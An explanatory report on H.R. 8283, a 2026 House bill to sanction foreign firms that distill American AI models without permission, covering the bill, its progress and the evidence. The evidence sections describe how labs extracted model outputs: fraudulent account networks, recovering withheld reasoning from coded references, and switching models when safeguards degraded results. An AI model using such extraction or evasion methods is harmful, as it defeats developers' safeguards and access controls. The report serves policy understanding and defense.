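# The 2026 House bill to sanction foreign firms that copy American AI models (H.R. 8283)

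## What would the bill do, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is a US House bill to penalize foreign companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models by using American ones without permission. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia, introduced it on April 15, 2026, with one original cosponsor, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. Bloomberg first reported the proposal that evening, from a draft of the text, in *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The article described an effort to identify entities in China and Russia that query American models and copy the results, and possibly penalize them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the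 bill a week later.

The bill has four steps: assess foreign parties, publish names, consider trade blacklisting, and allow property freezes. The Secretary of State, working with the other agencies that handle export policy, would first assess which foreign parties have carried out "model extraction attacks". The bill's term roughly means the unauthorized use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. The assessment would also cover foreign suppliers of accounts that give users in China or Russia access to models blocked in their location. The State Department would then publish the attackers' names on its website in an AI Model Extraction Attackers List.

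The two remaining steps concern penalties. An interagency committee would have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties. Sending listed parties specified US-controlled goods, software or technology requires a license. The President could also freeze any property the identified parties hold under US jurisdiction, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat.

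Much of this is optional. The committee must vote, but it may vote no, and the President need not block any assets. Being named on the public list carries no penalty in itself, so publicity is the only consequence the bill guarantees for an attacker the government has identified. The bill would also give American companies a confidential channel for reporting attacks to the Commerce Department and published guidance on how to detect and resist them. Huizenga's later version, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), keeps this outline but puts Commerce in charge of the assessment and the list.

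### How distillation works

The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher").

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at analyzing business data. It writes 50,000 questions, or has a program write them. One question might give a year of sales figures for four shops, note that revenue fell in March, and ask which shop accounts for the fall and how certain that conclusion is. The company sends each question to the teacher through the same paid interface that any business customer uses, and saves the answers, including the working. It then trains the student on these pairs of questions and answers. For each pair, the training program slightly adjusts the student's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, to make the saved answer more likely. After enough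 pairs, the student can answer new questions in roughly the way the teacher would.

The example resembles a real prompt that Anthropic repeatedly saw sent to its model, Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximation of that prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". The reasoning matters because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Developers can also collect other kinds of output. Anthropic reported that some users had Claude grade other answers against a rubric, so that the grades could steer another model's training. Others set out to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

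In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traced distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She explained that the purpose was to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that would be cheaper to run, so distillation did not begin as a way to copy a rival. The smaller model could learn from the larger one's internal probabilities, for instance that a picture was very likely a dog and just possibly a wolf. An outsider who pays for access to a modern language model usually sees only the finished text, so this kind of distillation is mostly a way to produce training data, which every developer needs in huge quantities.

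The student's developer acquires skill at the kinds of task it asked about, along with some of the teacher's style, but not the teacher's weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this "black-box distillation" because the copier never sees inside the teacher. Toner estimated that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who got that file would have the model itself, to run and alter at will, without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A developer that distills still needs its own partly trained model, chips and engineers. Toner concluded that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of the work and "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale".

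The sponsors have sometimes blurred this distinction. The bill's opening section lists model weights and model architectures (the designs of the models) among the things that foreign entities acquire through extraction attacks. *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, from the Michigan radio station WIRX, paraphrased Huizenga in the same terms and then quoted him: "It's called model extraction, or distillation." Toner's account is more accurate. Sending prompts to a model and saving the replies yields text, not the model's weights. The error doesn't defeat the case for the bill, but it overstates the loss. After an extraction attack, the American company still has a model that nobody else has, and the attacker has a model trained on its replies, which may or may not imitate it well.

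The word "theft" in the bill's title also needs careful reading. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an investigation that Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China released the day after the bill's introduction, says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense". The committee wrote that some of the conduct it described was plainly unlawful, and some exploited gaps that existing law does not clearly cover. When OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation by Chinese firms in early 2026, they called it a violation of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract.

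### Closed models, open-weight models and permission

The bill protects only closed-source AI models owned by US persons. It defines a model as closed-source if the owner keeps the weights and other key technical information private, requires users to accept terms of service or a contract, and gives them access only through an interface the owner controls. That interface can be a consumer product, such as a chatbot, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies automatically. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this type.

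The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. A company that wants the abilities of such a model has little need to distill it, because it can start from the model itself. American firms do this with Chinese models. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reported for the Associated Press that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, had built its latest product on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released openly. The bill does not cover American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models or Chinese firms that build on American ones. It also would not cover a Chinese laboratory that trained its own system on the outputs of an American open-weight model.

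Owners of closed models rely on distillation themselves and do not object to it in general. Google makes its Gemini Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than its largest ones, by distilling larger Gemini models. Academics routinely distill commercial models for research, which Toner described as largely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Terms of service tend to make the same distinction. A company that has spent heavily on research prices its model's answers for people who want the answers themselves, so a rival that buys them in bulk as training material gets part of the research for the price of the usage. Anthropic said rivals can do this in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but gave no figure for either.

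Owners also restrict access by location. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A developer in Beijing that wants to distill Claude must therefore get around this restriction before it can break the rule about outputs, and suppliers of accounts help it do so.

Under the bill, whether training on a model's replies counts as an attack depends on the owner's permission. The opening section calls training that respects the owner's terms "a legitimate research method", and the definitions exclude it from attacks. Two laboratories could send identical prompts to the same model and train identical student models on the replies, but the law would treat them differently if only one had the owner's consent. FDD Action, which lobbies for a hard line on China and has endorsed the bill, counts this distinction among the bill's strengths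 in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The group argues that the distinction lets the government pursue theft without burdening innovation. It also means that a private company's contract would help determine which foreign firms could face government sanctions.

### The sponsors' reasons

The bill's opening section calls the taking of model capabilities through extraction attacks a threat to US national security and foreign policy, and to American companies' intellectual property and competitiveness. It says the attacks give foreign adversaries "a short cut to acquiring advanced AI capabilities". In a statement that O'Brien quoted, Huizenga called them "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion and theft of U.S. intellectual property". The economic complaint is that American companies pay for the discoveries and Chinese companies then use them to compete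 at lower prices. Chinese officials reject the accusation as groundless.

Toner accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and that it helped them, but it was unclear from the public record how much. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. Their own researchers are inventive, and there are other ways to get American secrets, including hacking and insiders. The sponsors' argument still holds, since distillation is worth stopping even if it explains only part of Chinese progress, but stopping it should be expected to have a limited effect.

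The next reason for the bill concerns computer chips, and the sponsors often give it more prominence in their speeches. US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, on the theory that a country without them cannot train the best models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), judged that the controls had left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. Distillation can partly make up for that deficit, because a model's answers reflect some of the enormous amount of computing an American laboratory used to train it, and answers are easier to move across borders than chips.

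Two months before introducing the bill, Huizenga argued that China's chips cannot compete with America's, and so "Beijing is resorting to theft instead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). His examples included smuggled processors and distilled models. In an opening statement to the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar said that American laboratories make the best proprietary models with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and "that is why" Chinese laboratories turn to unauthorized distillation. FDD Action calls such distillation a loophole in the chip controls and says the bill would close it.

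"Loophole" overstates the case a little. Anthropic, which supports both chip controls and action against distillation, pointed out that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, because a laboratory still has to train the student model on the answers it collects. On that view, the controls already limit distillation to some degree. Distillation does save the computing that would otherwise go into producing good training data and finding out what works, and that saving may be large.

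Another concern is that copies will lack safeguards. The companies and the White House make this argument much more than the bill's sponsors do, and the bill's text does not mention it. American developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and add separate filters that screen what goes in and comes out. Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", and that the danger multiplies if the copier then releases the weights for anyone to download. It is plausible that the safeguards would be lost. A developer that collects answers about coding can use them to train a model to code, but they will include few refusals for the model to learn from. The copier also doesn't get the filters, which run on the American company's servers.

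Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science and technology adviser, went further in a memo of April 23, 2026. He wrote that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's warning, by contrast, applies even to copiers who have no bad intent but don't bother to put the protections back.

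The sponsors come nearest to this worry when they talk about military and cyber uses. Huizenga's statement on the bill said American models show "transformative cyber capabilities" that China must not be allowed to steal. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China wrote that China systematically absorbs capabilities acquired through commercial fraud into its military, intelligence and public security programs. Both statements concern who would hold the capability, so a model with all its refusals intact could still worry the sponsors. The bill's test, whether the model's owner gave permission, is narrower than either concern. A harmless copy made without consent would count as the product of an attack. The bill would not cover a dangerous model that a Chinese laboratory trained entirely on its own data.

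## How far has the bill got in Congress?

H.R. 8283 has passed only the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it on April 22, 2026, with no votes against. As of early December 2026, the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill, and no senator appears to have introduced a companion to it. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which often carries unrelated measures into law. That attempt seems to have failed in the House.

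### The committee vote

The Foreign Affairs Committee received the bill because it handles export controls. Moolenaar's select committee on China can investigate and recommend, but it cannot send legislation to the House floor. Bloomberg reported that the select committee wanted lawmakers to have the Commerce Department evaluate three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for the Entity List. Huizenga's bill doesn't name any companies, though Bloomberg noted that it might achieve the same thing indirectly. The select committee also wanted cases of unauthorized distillation to go to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which the bill does not provide for.

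The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 to report H.R. 8283 favorably as amended, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). That means sending the amended bill to the full House with a recommendation to pass it. The vote took place at a markup, a meeting where a committee debates, amends and votes on legislation. The committee dealt with 22 measures that day, most of them about export controls.

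The 43–0 vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because ten of the 22 measures at that meeting drew no opposing votes. Members approved the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and other countries of concern, by 36–8. H.R. 8283 was probably easier to support because its penalties would fall on foreign firms, while the MATCH Act would cost equipment makers some of their sales. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the White House and industry would object to the package, but the complaints it described were about limits on chipmaking tools, not penalties for distillation.

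Republicans made most of the statements about the bill. On the day of the vote, Moolenaar called the "bipartisan passage" of the package a critical step and thanked both Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, and Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*). Mast's remarks were about chipmaking equipment (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

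Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, celebrated a different bill from the same markup. That bill would station more export-control officers abroad, and her office's announcement, *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Huizenga and Meeks among the co-leads. Huizenga evidently works with Democrats on export controls, but both original sponsors of H.R. 8283 are Republicans, and the clearest evidence of Democratic support for it is the vote.

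The White House issued its memo on distillation the next day. Moolenaar said the memo "complements the work my colleagues and I are doing in Congress" and promised to keep working on legislation (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026).

### From State to Commerce

The committee adopted one amendment, offered by Huizenga, by voice vote. The U.S. House's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) replaces the State Department or its secretary with Commerce in nine places and deletes the words "acting through the Secretary of State" in a tenth. It does not change the definitions, deadlines or penalties. The version Huizenga filed for the defense bill in June has the same wording, so the move to Commerce dates from the April markup.

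| Task | As introduced, April 15 | As amended, April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Designate further countries of concern | State | Commerce |
| Carry out the first assessment of attackers and account suppliers | State | Commerce |
| Consult companies and experts for that assessment | Commerce | Commerce |
| Report the findings to Congress | Commerce | Commerce |
| Carry out later, routine assessments | Commerce | Commerce |
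| Receive companies' confidential reports of attacks | Commerce | Commerce |
| Publish the AI Model Extraction Attackers List | State | Commerce |
| Publish guidance on defending against attacks | Commerce | Commerce |
| Lead the committee vote on the Entity List | Commerce | Commerce |
| Freeze property | President, through State | President |

The bill originally divided the work awkwardly between the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Commerce. In the text the House published in April, State had to complete the first assessment within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but a later subsection required Commerce to consult companies "in conducting the assessment", as if Commerce were conducting it. Commerce then had another 30 days to report to Congress on what State had found. After that, Commerce would look for new attackers, and State would publish their names.

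The amendment makes Commerce responsible for the evidence, the finding and the publication. An American AI company that detected an attack would report it to Commerce, which would decide whether it met the bill's definition. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security also maintains the Entity List, so officials preparing a case for listing would work in the department that held the evidence. Under the original text, companies would have sent their confidential reports to Commerce while State made the first findings, so the two departments would have had to share the reports.

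State would keep a role, because the bill requires Commerce to coordinate with every agency on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that includes State. But State would no longer lead the assessment. The amended bill makes Commerce responsible for it, even though it must include a diplomatic strategy for getting allies to help detect and prevent attacks.

The change, which the committee made without a recorded vote, moves authority toward the Commerce Department and makes the bill depend more on that department's willingness to act. Commerce promotes American exports as well as restricting them, and Bloomberg Law noted in April that the Trump administration had so far held back on significant new curbs. Some committee members wanted to spread authority over export controls more widely. At the same markup, the committee voted 25–19, the closest result of the day,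 to approve a bill that would let the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, a senior interagency panel.

The amended bill leaves the power to freeze property with the President rather than moving it to Commerce. The original bill had the President act through the Secretary of State. The amended one names no department, so the President could give the job to the Treasury, which runs most American asset freezes.

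### What it would cost

On May 28 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how bills would affect the federal budget, published its figures for the version the committee had approved. It expected carrying out the bill to cost $35 million through 2031, or about $7 million a year from 2027. That would cover the equivalent of five full-time employees and their operating expenses, including online platforms for collecting and sharing signs of attacks. Most of the money would presumably go to the platforms and other running costs, since five salaries would account for only a small part of $7 million. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

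CBO expected more denials of export licenses and a few more penalties for breaking export or sanctions rules. It expected the penalties to affect "very few additional people and entities", too few to change federal revenue noticeably. This estimate concerns how many would pay penalties, not how many Chinese firms the government would name.

The bill would also impose some costs on American businesses. Banks and other firms would have to watch for transactions with sanctioned parties and block their assets, and some companies would lose sales that current law allows. CBO put the total well below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats the cost of a new private-sector mandate as significant. Its summary overstates the penalties, however. It says that foreign entities that illicitly access American models "would be subject to export controls and sanctions", but neither is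 mandatory.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Most bills that clear a committee never become law, often because leaders do not find floor time for them. Members try to get around this by attaching their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

Huizenga's amendment, dated June 16, would have added all of H.R. 8283 to the House's defense bill, H.R. 8800, as a new "Division E". The 19-page text that the House posted was written to amend Rules Committee Print 119–33, the version of the defense bill that the House was preparing to debate.

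Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. For a bill this size, the House Rules Committee usually proposes a "structured rule", a resolution that lists the amendments members may offer on the floor. The full House must adopt that resolution before debate can start. According to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8595* (2026), the House rejected a rule covering the defense bill on June 30, 2026, by 198 votes to 224. The House later debated the defense bill and voted on amendments.

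Huizenga's AI proposal was apparently not one of them. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of floor amendments and their outcomes, has an entry for Huizenga at No. 166, but that amendment concerns transfers of missile-related technology to Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact. The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a large package. The packages run roughly in alphabetical order by sponsor, so a second Huizenga amendment would normally appear beside the first, but the neighboring entries belong to Hudson and Jack. Moolenaar's entries, Nos. 201 and 202, deal with military construction in the Pacific Islands and monitoring equipment on rail cars.

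Most likely, the Rules Committee left the AI amendment out or Huizenga withdrew it. In either case, the House would not have voted the idea down. The amendment's subject alone does not explain its omission, because the House accepted other amendments only loosely connected to the military. Amendment No. 157, for example, reauthorized the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industrial resources to national defense. The House also adopted amendments on tracking Chinese AI capabilities and on protecting AI data centers from espionage, but neither would penalize distillation.

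### The position in December 2026

H.R. 8283 could still be added to the defense bill despite losing its place on the House floor. The House and Senate each write their own version of the defense bill, and negotiators then settle on a common text, sometimes adding provisions that neither chamber has voted on. On December 3, Congress was still weighing tighter chip controls for the defense bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

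Reports in early December named three bills as candidates for inclusion, and H.R. 8283 was not among them. All three deal with hardware:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. It cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee in January. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Mast had drawn on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration in revising it, and that Meeks praised the effort to find a compromise.
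- The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported AI chips are, to make smuggling harder. Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists the Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on March 26 as 42–0.
- The MATCH Act is the chipmaking-equipment bill that passed the same committee 36–8 on April 22.

Committee support does not explain why these three were ahead. H.R. 8283 had no opponents in committee, while the MATCH Act had eight and was still a candidate. The hardware bills may matter more to their backers, since chips are the main thing American export controls are meant to keep from Chinese AI developers. Members could also be more willing to delay a bill against distillation if they thought the administration could act without it.

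H.R. 8283 seems to have no companion bill in the Senate. A companion would probably go to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and is the Senate committee that would receive the bill's reports. Without a companion, the Senate could still take up the House bill if the House passed it, or accept its text in the defense bill. If the Senate debated the bill separately in the last weeks of the year, the two chambers would have little time to settle any differences.

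In October, after the June amendment, members of both parties introduced a bill that takes a different approach, and a joint House report on the copying of American models followed in November. The October bill concerns guidance against distillation, to come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary. It could cover how an AI company can spot coordinated accounts or limit what a copier can learn from a model's answers, but NIST has no power to blacklist a foreign firm or freeze its property.

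The October bill overlaps with Huizenga's only in the guidance that Commerce would have to publish within 210 days. It would probably also take a different path through Congress. Bills about NIST usually go to the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee, so this one could advance without Congress first settling who deserves sanctions. Foreign companies that got past the improved defenses would face no new penalty under the October bill.

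H.R. 8283 will lapse unless both chambers pass it by January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. Huizenga or another member could reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and have to go through committee again.

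## What evidence is there that foreign firms copy American models?

There is strong public evidence that Chinese companies have collected answers from American models on a huge scale without permission. None of the main company or government reports accuses a Russian developer of doing the same. It is much less clear how far the answers improved Chinese models. Most of the evidence comes from American AI companies, which can see the requests sent to their servers but usually cannot see what customers do with the replies.

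### What the companies reported

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy site Just Security. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

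In a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also reported suspicious activity from accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. It said other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)). OpenAI inferred this benefit from how the accounts used its models.

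Google reported the same month that one attack on its Gemini model had involved 100,000 queries. Its threat researchers also said such attempts had increased over the previous year. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to Congress that Elon Musk's company xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese firms.

Anthropic has published far more detail. In a February 2026 report, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its reply. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories, including the original three.

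| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
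| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | Coding, use of software tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Better training data from its own users' sessions |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given | Claude transcripts bought from data vendors |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to judge which company was most active. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with Moonshot's 250,000.

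Alibaba's total also overlaps with an earlier accusation. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Those exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day for the September figure. Either the traffic grew quickly after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

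Several of these companies wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning and sends customers a coded reference to it, which its servers use to retrieve the text if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Alibaba used a simpler method, adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer.

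### What the companies could see and what they inferred

Anthropic's counts measure traffic rather than training data. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and displayed the replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic said Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges, so some may never have been used to train a model. Zhipu ran reasoning it had already captured back through Claude to clean it up, so the same reasoning could be counted more than once.

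Anthropic's case for who sent the traffic seems fairly strong. For the February campaigns, Anthropic matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer might upgrade that quickly, but the timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

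It is harder to show from outside what the Chinese companies did with the replies. Anthropic said Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, a claim about events inside Alibaba. But Anthropic may have had an unusually good view of such events. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so instructions and code for that work would have passed through Anthropic's servers.

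Anthropic released totals, descriptions and sample prompts, but not the account records outsiders would need to check its attributions. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports tighter controls on them. These facts call for some caution about its conclusions but give little reason to doubt that the traffic existed, since OpenAI and Google reported the same kind of activity on their own services.

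### The accusation against Moonshot

The White House made its most specific accusation on July 22, 2026. Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Moonshot's K3 model. Fable was then Anthropic's most capable public model. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

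Moonshot had released Kimi K3 six days earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and that Moonshot said it outperformed every rival except Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot, a Chinese company, had used the best American model on the market to help build a model nearly as good, which it was about to give away.

Some researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argued that two weeks was too short to collect so many answers, train on them and launch the result, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), which cited TechCrunch. Hancock dated Fable's public availability from July 1, but the model had been online earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department export-control directive on June 12 forced Anthropic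 to take it offline worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Moonshot therefore had a brief chance to collect answers before the shutdown.

Even so, nobody could have trained a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's answers between June and mid-July. Moonshot could have added those answers near the end of training, since developers usually finish a model by training it on a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples. Hancock's objection is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out Kratsios's narrower statement that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing K3.

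Anthropic's September report supports only part of the accusation. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the three months around K3's release, and describes a large network of accounts used to reach Claude. But it says only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the one it describes is Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic described in most detail, the great majority of requests went to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models.

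The claim that Moonshot distilled Claude is well supported by public evidence, while the claim about Fable depends on information that Kratsios mentioned but did not present. Anthropic published only some of its cases, and the White House may have information from elsewhere.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested another kind of proof the day before. He told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models, according to Asia Times. A real watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer plants in its model's output. Finding one would fill the main gap in the companies' evidence by connecting the copied answers to the finished Chinese model. But Bessent named no model and described no test, and he may have meant only that Chinese models sometimes sound like American ones. A model can pick up such habits from the many chatbot answers that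 people have posted online.

### What the agencies and House committees added

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). Anthropic's September report lists all of these except StepFun, and also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime.

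The advisory is useful mainly because it also covers models other than Claude. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused DeepSeek of running organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok. They said Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and that Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. They also said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

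The agencies give only a rough total of billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. Anthropic's September counts alone add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly all from May to July 2026. The agencies may have finished their count earlier or included only what they could confirm.

They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of accusing Beijing of ordering them. Reuters reached a compatible conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but that the government documents do not instruct companies to distill American models (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown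 rivals* (2026)).

In their joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's select committee stated as their third finding that "much of [China's] apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the same finding, they faulted American firms for helping to supply data that trains Chinese models.

This finding is not fully independent of the earlier evidence. The committees consulted American AI developers and drew on the September advisory. They also requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, while studying why American companies use Chinese models. Such documents can show how those models perform and what they cost, but they offer little evidence of how Chinese developers trained them. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have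 seen better evidence than the public has.

Outsiders can read the accusations but can check few of them, because the companies hold the underlying account records and the government holds whatever intelligence supports its statements about Moonshot and Beijing. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its February memo publicly. Anthropic's reports and the agencies' advisory are also public.

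### What Chinese researchers have published

The easiest evidence to check comes from Chinese researchers, some of whom have described in their own papers how they trained models on the output of American models. Reuters collected several examples.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 examples in two languages. An Alibaba team reported in April 2025 that it had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined the answers before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating groups of AI agents, which helped train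 a smaller model to do that job.

These papers show that Chinese developers train on answers from American models, and some developers say so openly. The papers don't establish that the secret, industrial campaigns described by Anthropic and the agencies took place, because the published experiments used thousands of examples, while those campaigns were said to involve millions of exchanges through false accounts. They do show that even a small collection of answers can be useful to a developer. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team could pay for an expensive query once, keep a good answer, and train on it repeatedly.

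### How China and the accused companies replied

The Chinese government denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the claim about Moonshot "entirely unfounded", and an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, later dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply to the American accusations on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some already lead the world. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

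The timing argument has the same weakness as Hancock's. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to have built a whole model from a new American one in so short a time, but MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that a laboratory can quickly start collecting the new model's answers for a model it is already training.

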